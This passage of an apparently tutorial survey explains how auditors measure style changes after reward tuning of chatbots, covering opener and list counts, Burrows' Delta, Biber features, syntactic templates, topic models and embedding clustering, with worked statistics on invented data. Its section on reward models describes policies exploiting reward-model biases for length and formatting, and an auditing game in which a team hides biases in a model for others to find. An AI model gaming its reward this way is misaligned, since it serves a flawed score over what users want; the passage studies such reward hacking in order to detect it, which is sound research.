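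A language model can also apply the definition. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o decide whether each response was formatted as a list and whether the query had asked for one, explicitly or implicitly. This can catch single-line lists, but it costs more than matching a pattern, and the labels may change with a newer model. Whichever method auditors choose, they should read a few dozen responses that it flagged and a few dozen that it didn't.

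### Openers

The first words of a response are easy to count, and tuning can change them greatly. *BLEUBERI* (2025) describes Qwen2.5 models tuned with an unusual reward, word overlap with a reference answer. After this tuning, 51.6% of the 3-billion-parameter model's responses and 27.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's began with "Certainly!". When the reward came from a reward model instead, the most common opener was "Sure!", at 70.6% and 35.2%. An auditor who counted only "Certainly" would have missed the similar habit in this second pair of models.

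"Certainly!" appeared in fewer than 1% of the reference answers, so the reward is very unlikely to have favoured it directly. The paper's explanation is that training amplified a slight tendency from pretraining. An opener count can therefore show a large shift, but not that the reward directly favoured the opener.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) checks that its synthetic user requests don't all start alike by measuring the share that begin with the most common five-word sequence, a count that needs no list of phrases. The most common opening accounted for 2.9% of 6,700 requests. For chatbot responses, five words may be too many, because "Sure! Here are some ideas" and "Sure! Here is a recipe" would count as different openings. Repeating the count with one, two and three words solves this.

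### Separating a habit from longer answers

In the invented data, exclamation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per response, but the rate per 1,000 words stayed the same. The tuned policy's responses contain more exclamation marks only because they are longer.

Punctuation should be counted per 1,000 words, but openers and closing offers of help should be counted per response, because each can occur only once in a response. Suppose half of the responses open with "Certainly!" both before and after tuning, while the average length grows from 200 to 300 words. The rate per 1,000 words would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 only because the responses got longer.

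Analysts can calculate the rate of a mark by dividing total marks by total words or by averaging the rates of individual responses. The average can be erratic, since a five-word response with one exclamation mark has a rate of 200 per 1,000 words. Totals give more weight to long responses. If the two methods give different estimates of the change after tuning, the change probably differs between short and long responses.

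Bullet lists are harder to correct, because the count only records whether a response has one. A rough calculation shows how much length could explain. The starting policy uses a list in 18% of responses, which average 200 words. If every stretch of 200 words had an independent 18% chance of containing a list, a 300-word response would contain one with probability

$$1-(1-0.18)^{1.5} = 0.26$$

The tuned policy uses lists in 64% of its responses. On this assumption length explains about 8 of the 46 percentage points.

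A more careful approach is to compare responses of similar length. But at 250 words, this compares the starting policy's longer answers with the tuned policy's shorter ones, and these may come from different kinds of prompt. Lists may also be why responses grew, in which case holding length fixed removes part of the effect under study.

Whether to correct for length depends on the question. A correction is useful when the question is which of two models gives better answers and the judge may favor long ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a statistical model to an automatic judge's preferences and predicts what they would be if both answers were equally long. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of chatbots and the ranking at Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

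If tuning makes outputs 50% longer, that is itself a finding, and often the largest one. It belongs at the top of the results, before any rates.

### A paired interval for bullet lists

The share of responses with a bullet list rose from 18% to 64%, but 1,000 prompts are only a sample, so the estimate needs a margin of error. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the tuned policy used a list, $c$ the number on which only the starting policy did, and $n$ the number of prompts. The difference and its standard error are

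$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

With $b = 490$, $c = 30$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the difference is 0.46 and the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\sqrt{520-\frac{460^2}{1{,}000}} = 0.0176$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.4 percentage points, to either side, so the increase is between about 42.6 and 49.4 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give 3.8 points either side. Pairing narrows the interval only modestly here because the policies use lists on the same prompts only a little more often than they would by chance.

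McNemar's test is a simple test that uses the same counts. On 520 prompts, only one of the two policies wrote a list. If tuning had no effect on lists, it would be equally likely to be either policy, so the tuned policy would account for about 260 of these prompts, with a standard deviation of 11.4. It actually accounts for 490, about 20 standard deviations more.

None of this allows for errors in the rule. Suppose it wrongly detects a list in 5% of the responses that have none. If that error rate is the same for both policies, it shrinks a true difference of 46 points to 43.7. Unequal error rates are a bigger problem because they can create a difference where none exists, for instance if the tuned policy writes more code and the rule counts some of it as lists.

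Small counts can mislead even when the counting rule is perfect. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares the raw and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. The raw model used four em dashes in 8,186 words and the chat model none in 9,241. This is weak evidence of a change, because if both models had the same underlying rate, all four dashes would appear in the same model's essays about 13% of the time. The drop in Markdown features from 28 to 5 is more convincing, although a single heavily formatted essay could account for much of it. That drop is also contrary to the common expectation that tuning for chat adds formatting.

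### Function words and Burrows' Delta

Scholars were counting marks of style long before chatbots, mainly to work out who wrote a disputed text. The statisticians Mosteller and Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, essays on the United States Constitution whose authorship was partly in dispute. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) credits them with establishing that common grammatical words identify an author largely regardless of topic. These *function words*, which a stop list deletes, include articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that function words occur everywhere, depend only weakly on the subject and are hard for writers to control consistently.

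Burrows' Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002, combines many such words into one distance. The analyst takes the $m$ most frequent words in a collection, often a hundred or more. Let $f_i(A)$ be the share of word $i$ in text $A$, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of that share across the collection. Then

$$z_i(A) = \frac{f_i(A)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|\,z_i(A)-z_i(B)\,\bigr|$$

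These z-scores differ from the ones used to rank words by log-odds ratio because they are divided by how much a word's share normally varies from text to text. A larger sample therefore does not automatically produce a larger score. If the share of "the" typically varies by 0.5 percentage points, a rise from 5.0% to 5.2% adds 0.4 to the sum. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ keeps the most common words from dominating the total.

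In authorship studies, the candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) finds that the closest text to the Gospel of Luke is the Acts of the Apostles, which tradition attributes to the same writer. The paper also warns against including names such as "Oliver", whose frequencies differ greatly between texts for reasons unrelated to style. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) notes that none of the formula's many variants is best for every collection.

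Single chatbot responses are too short for stable word shares, so an auditor would join them into blocks of several thousand words. Delta between the two policies means little by itself, so the auditor would compare it with Delta between two random halves of the starting policy's responses, which shows how large the distance is when nothing has changed. A clearly larger value between the policies indicates a shift. To identify what shifted, the auditor has to look at which words contribute most to the sum. Overuse of a word such as "goblin" will not appear there, because Delta uses only the most frequent words and "goblin" is never among them.

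Simpler summaries of function words are easier to interpret. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) uses the share of words that are function words and the share that are among the 50 most frequent words. If a policy's sentences become denser in nouns and adjectives, both shares will probably fall.

### Biber's grammatical features

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a study of speech and writing based on 67 linguistic features, such as passives without a named agent, hedges ("almost", "something like") and nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development", "robustness"). A program labels each word with its part of speech, looks for the patterns that define each feature, and reports most features as rates. This method also produces errors. For example, a rule that finds nominalizations by their endings alone would count "station" and "cement". Biber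 then used factor analysis, a method for finding variables that rise and fall together, to combine the features into a few dimensions, such as how narrative a text is.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured 66 of these features in text from six models: the raw and chat versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. They took 12,000 English texts from six genres, gave each model about the first 500 words of each text, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the result with what the human author wrote next.

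The chat models shared a dense, noun-heavy style. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". It used nominalizations 2.1 times as often as people did and agentless passives about half as often. The raw Llama models stayed much closer to human rates, and larger models differed little in style from smaller ones. A classifier using the features correctly identified which of the seven sources wrote a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model.

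Since the raw and chat versions of Llama share their pretraining, the contrast is good evidence that later training produced the style, but it doesn't separate the effects of training on sample answers from those of training on preferences. Reinhart and colleagues also dropped every text for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, leaving 8,290. Dropping them makes sense for comparing prose, but an auditor should count the refusals first, because a change in refusals is part of the change in the model's outputs.

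Other studies have similar findings. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that raw models generally matched human style better than chat models did across English and Czech. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older raw models with newer chat models, so it cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect of model generation.

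Two refinements carry over well to audits. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales each difference between model and human by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of the same human text. An audit comparing two policies can instead use the variation between two responses that the starting policy gives to the same prompt. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the features separately for conversation, how-to guides, fiction and other kinds of text. If a policy becomes more formal in casual chat and less formal in technical answers, an overall average could hide both changes.

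### Repeated sentence patterns

Some habits of style are grammatical patterns that aren't on any standard list. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) look for such patterns by replacing every word with its part of speech and searching for recurring sequences. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only one word, but both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. Shaib and colleagues call such a sequence a *syntactic template* if it recurs often enough, and keep the 100 most frequent in each collection. The rule for finding templates is fixed, but the templates come from the data, so the method can find patterns that nobody thought to look for.

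Shaib and colleagues compared nine models with human writers on three summarizing tasks. For film reviews, an average of 95% of the models' summaries contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38% of the human-written ones. The researchers also divided the number of templates by the number of words, because longer texts have more room for templates. By this measure, GPT-4o and OLMo-7B (both 0.041) and Mistral-7B (0.043) scored close to the human-written summaries (0.040), but Llama-3-70B scored much higher (0.151).

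Shaib and colleagues conclude that most models use more templates per word than people do. This holds for the film reviews and news, but only two of the nine models exceeded the human rate for summaries of medical evidence, probably because people also write such summaries to a formula.

Templates may come from pretraining rather than tuning. For OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, about three quarters of the templates were among the common sequences in a sample of the pretraining data, compared with about a third of other sequences. An auditor would need to count the same templates in the starting policy's responses before calling any of them new.

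### Length and formatting in reward models

Length was the first style count to cast serious doubt on reward tuning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama-7B models against reward models for three tasks, and responses grew longer in all three. On WebGPT, which consists of general questions, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. They then sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The rise within bins made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on dialogues and 53% on technical questions. The 2% figure is less reliable because few of the tuned WebGPT responses were as short as the original ones. A gentler version of the tuning, which left more overlap in length, gave 15%.

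They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT responses to the starting policy's 56% of the time, nearly matching the 58% for ordinary tuning. These responses averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave longer responses, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. So tuning for length must have changed something else that the annotators liked, which measuring length alone would not reveal.

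Zhang and colleagues extended the question to formatting. For each of six patterns, including lists, bold text and emoji, they made 200 pairs of responses that differed only in that pattern. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time. One open reward model scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time but the emoji version higher only 15% of the time, so tuning a model to raise that score could well make emoji rarer.

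They then trained a reward model on data without these patterns, and it scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. Adding examples that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. Policies tuned against biased reward models of this kind used more lists and bold text. Policies tuned against the reward model trained on the cleaned data also used more formatting, as that model still had a slight bias towards bold.

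Since then it has become harder to predict whether a reward model favours long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing how often each ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was padded (477 words). An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalized them, sometimes so strongly that they ranked a shorter wrong answer above a padded correct one. A policy whose answers get shorter may therefore also be exploiting its reward model.

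A reward model's preference for a feature is a flaw only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people. The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, about as often as people chose it. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, but people chose it only 33.7% of the time. This suggests that extra length is more likely than extra lists to reflect a flaw in the reward model, though people judged only 100 pairs for each feature.

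These people disliked length that came from padding. Ordinarily, longer answers often contain more information, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) finds that this is how length influences automatic judges. This may be why length can seem good in ordinary comparisons but bad in controlled ones. Ordinary comparisons also contain exceptions, and *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

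### What a fixed list misses

The main limit of style counts is that they measure only what someone thought to count. For example, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted Chatbot Arena's rankings for length and Markdown, and the order of the models changed. Length had by far the largest effect, according to Arena, the site's operator. Newer models then began to seem more emotionally expressive, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and sentiment to the correction, which had covered neither.

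An auditor who tracks only a few features, such as length, can even mistake a failed repair for a successful one. When Lamparth and colleagues tuned a Llama model with a length penalty, its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Neither the added confidence nor the extra errors appeared when they tuned it without the penalty.

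Some flaws are too odd to appear on a standard list of style features. *Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces 52 reward-model biases from an auditing game, an exercise in which one team hides a flaw in a model and others try to find it. One bias favours chocolate in recipes, even where it is completely inappropriate. Another favours colour words in Spanish responses, and a third favours a pair of bullet lists titled "compare" and "contrast" with the same number of items in each. A count of bullet lists might pick up the third bias, given enough suitable prompts. A word list drawn from responses to recipe prompts would probably reveal the chocolate bias.

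The best reply to this objection is that a long list adds very little work. Biber's features, the Markdown marks, common openers, emoji, hedges and expressions of confidence come to about 100 counts, and an ordinary computer can calculate them for a few thousand responses in minutes. Testing 100 features instead of one raises the z-score threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5 under the Bonferroni correction, still well below the 4.6 needed for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. If auditors later think of another feature, they can count it in the stored responses, but they should test it on new prompts if those responses gave them the idea.

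## Topic models and why they often miss a change of style

A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. It needs no rule, unlike a style count, and it doesn't score each word separately, as a word list does. It could therefore detect a change spread over dozens of words, none of which would stand out on its own, but in practice it is much better at finding what texts are about than how a policy writes them.

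### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). It starts from an imaginary way of writing a text. The analyst fixes the number of topics in advance, say 20, and each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The imaginary writer then follows three steps:

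1. Draw the text's mixture of topics from a Dirichlet distribution. An answer about bread might get 70% baking, 20% health and 10% something else.
2. For each word, pick a topic at random according to that mixture.
3. Pick the word itself at random from that topic's list of probabilities.

Let $\theta_{d,k}$ be the share of topic $k$ in text $d$, and $\beta_{k,w}$ the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$. Then the chance that any given word of the text is $w$ is

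$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{d,k}\,\beta_{k,w}$$

If "flour" has a probability of 3% in the baking topic and almost zero elsewhere, it should make up about 2.1% of the bread answer.

Nobody writes like this, and the model ignores word order. It is useful because a program can work backwards from the words to find topics and mixtures that would make those words likely. An exact solution is impractical to compute, so Blei and colleagues use an approximation that alternates between two steps. The first uses the current topics to estimate each text's mixture and the probable topic of each word. The second re-estimates the topics from those assignments. The program repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

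A topic is usually printed as a list of its most probable words. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 news articles and named one of them "Education". Its list begins "school, students, schools, education, teachers", but further down it includes "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", which come from Haitian politics. The name is the analyst's interpretation of the first few words, and it can hide other words that the model grouped with them.

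### Comparing two policies

To compare policies, the auditor fits one model to all 2,000 responses at once. Two separate models would produce two sets of topics with no fixed correspondence between them. The auditor then takes the average difference in each topic's share across the $n$ prompts:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta^{T}_{i,k}-\theta^{S}_{i,k}\right)$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the tuned and starting policies' responses to prompt $i$. Each response counts once, however often it repeats a word such as "radar", so two responses out of 1,000 can move this average by at most 0.2 percentage points.

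The structural topic model builds the comparison into the model itself. Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2019), in *stm*, describe software that lets facts about a text, such as its author, influence its topics in two ways. The first concerns how much of the text each topic takes up:

$$\theta_d \sim \mathrm{LogisticNormal}(X_d\gamma,\ \Sigma)$$

In an audit, $X_d$ would record which policy wrote response $d$, and $\gamma$ would measure how much the policy changes each topic's share. A logistic-normal distribution draws numbers from a bell curve and converts them into positive shares that add up to one, and $\Sigma$ describes how the topics vary together. The software can also include uncertainty about the shares in the margin of error. If $X_d$ contains only the policy, the model doesn't account for responses coming in pairs, so the simple paired difference is still worth calculating.

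Roberts and colleagues fitted 20 topics to American political blogs from 2008. A topic about the Bush presidency took up a larger share of liberal posts than of conservative ones.

The author can also influence the wording within a topic:

$$\beta_{d,k} \propto \exp\left(m+\kappa^{(t)}_{k}+\kappa^{(c)}_{y_d}+\kappa^{(i)}_{y_d,k}\right)$$

Each term holds one number per word. The baseline $m$ reflects how common the word is overall. The other terms adjust that baseline for topic $k$ ($\kappa^{(t)}_k$), for the author's group $y_d$ in every topic ($\kappa^{(c)}_{y_d}$), and for that group in topic $k$ alone ($\kappa^{(i)}_{y_d,k}$). On the blogs, liberals writing about the Guantanamo prison favoured "torture", while conservatives favoured "illegal" and "law".

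For an audit of style, $\kappa^{(c)}$ is the most useful part of the model. If a tuned policy writes "certainly" whatever the subject, that word should get a high value. But $\kappa^{(c)}$ is itself a word list, close to a smoothed log-odds ratio with the subject held roughly constant. An auditor who looks only at topic shares would miss this change in wording.

### The case against topic models

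The argument that topic models suit this job badly has four premises:

- Topics form around words that occur in the same texts, which mostly means words about the same subject.
- Both policies answer the same prompts, so subject topics have nearly equal shares in the two sets.
- Standard preparation deletes punctuation, markup and common words before the model is fitted.
- Much of what tuning changes lies in exactly that deleted material.

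If all four premises hold, a comparison of topic shares will show very little difference, even where any reader would notice one. Earlier studies' counts of lists, bold text, openers and function words support the last premise well. The claims about shared prompts and preparation need more care.

Tuning sometimes changes what a model writes about, even when the prompts are the same. A policy that refuses to explain how to pick a lock writes little about locks, and one that has learned to add warnings writes about risk in answers to questions that never mentioned it. If tuning adds a 30-word disclaimer to 30% of responses, and those responses are 300 words long, a disclaimer topic would have an average share of about 3% across all responses. A topic model has a fair chance of finding a topic of that size.

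The new wording might not form a separate topic. "Consult" and "doctor" mostly follow questions about health, so the model may include them in a health topic that grows slightly for no obvious reason. Offers of further help follow every kind of question and should separate more easily. But every word in "let me know if you need anything else" is on SMART, a long and commonly used stop list, so removing the words on that list would delete the whole phrase.

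Longer answers can also make topic shares misleading. If 180 of the 200 words in the starting policy's response concern the subject, the subject's share is 90%. If tuning adds 100 words of general encouragement, the share drops to 60%, although the response still has 180 words about the subject. Multiplying each share by the length of the response shows whether the number of words about a topic fell.

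Roberts and colleagues list the most common steps in preparing text as *stemming* (cutting words to their roots), dropping punctuation and removing stop words. According to the software's manual, CRAN's *Estimation of the Structural Topic Model*, stripping extra white space is the only cleaning step that the text processor always performs. An auditor can switch off the others and replace each bullet with an invented word such as "listitem", which the processor then treats like any other word.

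This answers the objection about deleted markup, but it removes much of the reason for using a topic model, because anyone who has written a rule to find bullets can count them directly. The model might still provide evidence of which habits occur together, for instance a topic in which list items, headings and bold text all rank highly.

Some newer methods set common words aside even without a stop list. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue that training a sparse autoencoder amounts to fitting a topic model to embeddings instead of words. To describe the autoencoder's features in words, they estimate which words each feature makes likely, and they use a separate background distribution to account for words that are frequent everywhere. This gives cleaner subject labels, but a habit that appears in every answer could end up in the background.

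### "Certainly", lists and emoji in the invented data

Standard preparation may remove "certainly" before the model sees the text, because the word is also on the SMART stop list. A shorter stop list would keep it, but the Snowball stemmer, which the *stm* software uses, would then cut it to "certain", and the model would count it as the same word as in "in certain cases".

If the auditor switches off both steps, "certainly" is still so rare that even a topic containing only that word would grow by less than a fifth of a percentage point. More probably, the model would spread the word thinly over many topics, because it appears alongside every subject.

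A change of style could also land in a general topic. The most common topic in the blog data was general, with "one", "like" and "get" as its top words, and Roberts and colleagues call it not very interpretable. An analyst interested in politics can skip such a topic, but an auditor of style should read the responses that score highest on it, because a chatty or formal manner would probably show up there.

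Removing punctuation also removes bullet markers. If the auditor instead replaces each marker with the token "listitem", and the average list has six items, the starting policy's responses contain 1,080 of these tokens and the tuned policy's contain 3,840. Their share of all the text rises from about 0.5% to 1.3%. The share of responses with a list rises far more, but a topic's share measures how much of the text it takes up, and list markers take up very little.

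The program may remove emoji, depending on how it defines punctuation. If it keeps them, it counts each kind as a separate word. The invented data has 125 responses with emoji. If each used one emoji and there were 30 kinds, the average kind would appear in about four responses. Analysts often drop words that rare, sometimes keeping only those that appear in at least five texts. Replacing every emoji with the same token avoids this, but the token would still be too rare to affect any topic much.

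So the changes in the use of "certainly", lists and emoji, three of the clearest in the data, would barely affect the topic shares. A topic model would be more useful if the tuned policy had begun to recommend professional help or steer answers towards a particular subject.

### Do people understand the topics?

Once a topic's share has changed, someone still has to say what the topic is. Developers used to judge topic models by how well they predicted the words of new texts. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether models that predict well also have topics that people understand. They fitted three kinds of model, including LDA, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They then paid online workers to do two tasks.

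In *word intrusion*, workers saw a topic's five most probable words and one intruder from another topic, and had to find the intruder. The intruder is easy to find in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". In one political topic, seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", which the model had placed in that topic. In *topic intrusion*, workers saw the title and opening of an article with four topics and had to pick the topic that did not belong.

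The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, generally predicted new text best, but it did worst on both human tasks. Models with more topics also tended to predict better, but their topics were often harder to understand. An auditor who chooses the number of topics by predictive fit alone may therefore end up with topics that are hard to name.

These tests can underrate topics that capture style, because Chang and colleagues told workers to focus on what the words mean and to ignore their grammatical use and spelling. A topic consisting of "certainly", "great", "hope" and "happy" might capture a chatbot's manner well, yet workers could struggle to find the intruder because the words share no subject.

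### Automatic scores for coherence

Human tests are slow, so developers turned to automatic measures of whether a topic's words belong together. The most common is normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words it is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

where $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the chance of finding both words in the same short stretch of text, often ten words, in a reference collection such as Wikipedia. The score is zero if the words occur independently and approaches one if they only ever occur together. A topic's score combines all pairs of its top words.

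In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) checked whether automated coherence scores still agreed with human judgment for newer models based on neural networks. They surveyed 40 papers that introduced such models and claimed better coherence, and found that none had systematically tested this agreement. They then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with at least fifteen workers judging each topic.

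D-VAE, one of the neural models, clearly scored best on NPMI. In human evaluations, it did better on word intrusion, but LDA did better when workers rated how related the words were. Hoyle and colleagues also simulated many comparisons between sets of topics. Even the most reliable automatic measure indicated a significant difference about a fifth of the time when the human scores showed no meaningful one.

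This is partly because NPMI favours obscure topics. One D-VAE topic of financial abbreviations ("6mo", "otc", "qtr") had a very high NPMI of 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. Removing answers from workers who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's human ratings, but the automatic measures still exaggerated the differences between models.

Two of their examples are relevant to style. One LDA topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", and a D-VAE topic contained "condolences", "mourns", "heartfelt" and "esteemed". Only 23% of workers found the intruder in each. Yet both topics describe a recognizable kind of text, property listings and death notices, which is close to what an auditor of style wants to find. Both topics had fairly good NPMI scores because their words occur close together. A chatbot's habits would probably score lower, since an opening "Certainly!" and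 a closing "Hope this helps!" are rarely within ten words of each other.

### Topics written by language models

A language model can describe topics in sentences, so readers don't have to guess a theme from a list of words. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, tested whether this helps people understand a large collection of documents. They chose LDA to represent the older methods after it grouped documents better in simulations than several newer rivals, including BERTopic, which clusters embeddings. They compared LDA with two automatic language-model tools, TopicGPT and LLooM, and with their own system, BASS, in which a language model suggests labels and the user accepts or changes them.

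The study had 120 participants, 15 for each tool on each of two collections. One collection held summaries of bills from the United States Congress, and the other held 2,000 science-fiction summaries written by a language model. Participants answered questions that required them to draw on many documents, first from their own knowledge and then with the tool.

Answers generally moved closer to the reference answers after people used a tool, and by this automatic measure the language-model tools had no clear advantage over LDA. But when human judges compared pairs of answers about the bills, they preferred those from all three groups that had used language models to those from the LDA group. TopicGPT did badly on the science fiction, where it produced one broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. Answers written with BASS ranked first on both collections, though its users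 complained about the effort.

The preference for language-model topics on the bills may partly reflect better wording. Some participants, including 13% of those using TopicGPT, copied the topic descriptions into their answers, whereas LDA gave its users only keywords. Li and colleagues found that LDA's groupings matched the bills' official categories slightly better than TopicGPT's did (0.27 against 0.23 on the adjusted Rand index, where zero is chance) and clearly better than LLooM's (0.16). LDA users found the keywords confusing at first, and some topics contained vague words such as "thing" and "matter".

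All the questions in this study concerned what the documents were about, so it provides no direct evidence on style. But language-model tools can work from the original text, which is an advantage when describing style. Boissier, Sen and Rychkova (2026), in *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis*, kept the stop words when they asked GPT-5 for topics, because removing them might have changed its answers. Keeping stop words would also leave a phrase like "let me know if you need anything else" intact.

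## Clustering embedded responses and reading the clusters

Clustering groups responses whose embeddings lie close together. An embedding model works on ordinary text, so the analyst does not have to delete common words or reduce words to their stems first. If tuning has taught the policy a new kind of answer, such as a refusal followed by a helpline number, those answers may form a cluster made up almost entirely of the tuned policy's responses.

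### From responses to clusters

Grootendorst (2022) presents BERTopic, the best-known pipeline, as an alternative to LDA. BERTopic embeds each text, reduces the dimensions of the embeddings, clusters the texts and picks out typical words for each cluster.

A popular small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gives 384 numbers per text. In so many dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours can be nearly the same distance away, which makes groups hard to find. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions by keeping only the few directions along which the points vary most. BERTopic instead uses UMAP, which finds each point's nearest neighbours and then looks for a layout in fewer dimensions that keeps those neighbours together.

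The simplest way to cluster the reduced points is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters $K$, and the program looks for the centres $\boldsymbol\mu_1,\dots,\boldsymbol\mu_K$ and the assignment $c(i)$ of each response $\mathbf{x}_i$ to a centre that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

K-means starts from provisional centres, assigns every response to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its responses, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

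BERTopic uses HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and needs no fixed number of clusters. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) gives the distance it works with:

$$D_{ij}=\max\{r_i,\ r_j,\ d_{ij}\}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the ordinary distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $r_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, for a $k$ that the analyst chooses. A point in a sparse region therefore counts as far from every other point. The program links the points into a tree, keeps the dense branches as clusters, and leaves the remaining points unassigned.

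All this takes little computing time. In *TopiCLEAR*, Fujita, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) timed several methods on 100,000 news headlines with an ordinary laptop. BERTopic took 75 seconds and a version of their own method based on PCA and k-means took 9, not counting the time to compute the embeddings.

The auditor clusters both policies' responses together and compares how many of each policy's responses fall in each cluster. Suppose one of 20 clusters holds 50 tuned and 40 starting responses, including both responses to 35 of the prompts. Then it holds only the tuned response for 15 prompts and only the starting response for 5. By McNemar's test, used earlier for bullet lists, this split is 2.2 standard deviations from even, below the 3.0 that a Bonferroni correction for 20 clusters requires. The test is valid even though the clusters come from the same data, because the clustering program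 runs without labels showing which policy wrote each response. It is no longer valid if the auditor tries many clusterings and reports the one with the largest gap.

### Typical words for each cluster

To name a cluster, BERTopic joins all its texts into one long document and gives each word $t$ in cluster $c$ the weight

$$W_{t,c}=\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

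where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is the word's count in the cluster, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ its count in all clusters together, and $A$ the average number of words per cluster. Grootendorst calls this class-based TF-IDF. The weight is high for words that are frequent in the cluster and rare elsewhere.

Suppose the 500,000 words of the invented data fall into ten clusters of equal size, one about baking. "Flour" occurs almost only in that cluster, while "the" and "certainly" are spread evenly across all ten.

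| Word | Uses in all clusters | Uses in the baking cluster | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 25,600 | 2,560 | 2,772 |
| "flour" | 200 | 190 | 1,050 |
| "certainly" | 640 | 64 | 280 |

"The" still ranks first, so analysts tend to bring back the stop list at this stage. "Certainly" has the same weight in all ten clusters, so it doesn't help name any of them, even though 600 of its 640 uses come from the tuned policy.

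Grootendorst also describes a variant that computes the weights separately for each period or author within a cluster. If the weights are computed for each policy instead, "certainly" has a weight of 17 in the baking cluster for the starting policy and 262 for the tuned one. This comparison would reveal the habit, but only by counting words, as the wording term in the structural topic model does.

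A language model can turn a cluster's keywords into a readable label. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network whose members are all AI agents, sent Claude Sonnet 4 each cluster's keywords and a sample text and asked for a label of three to six words.

### Why clusters tend to follow the prompts

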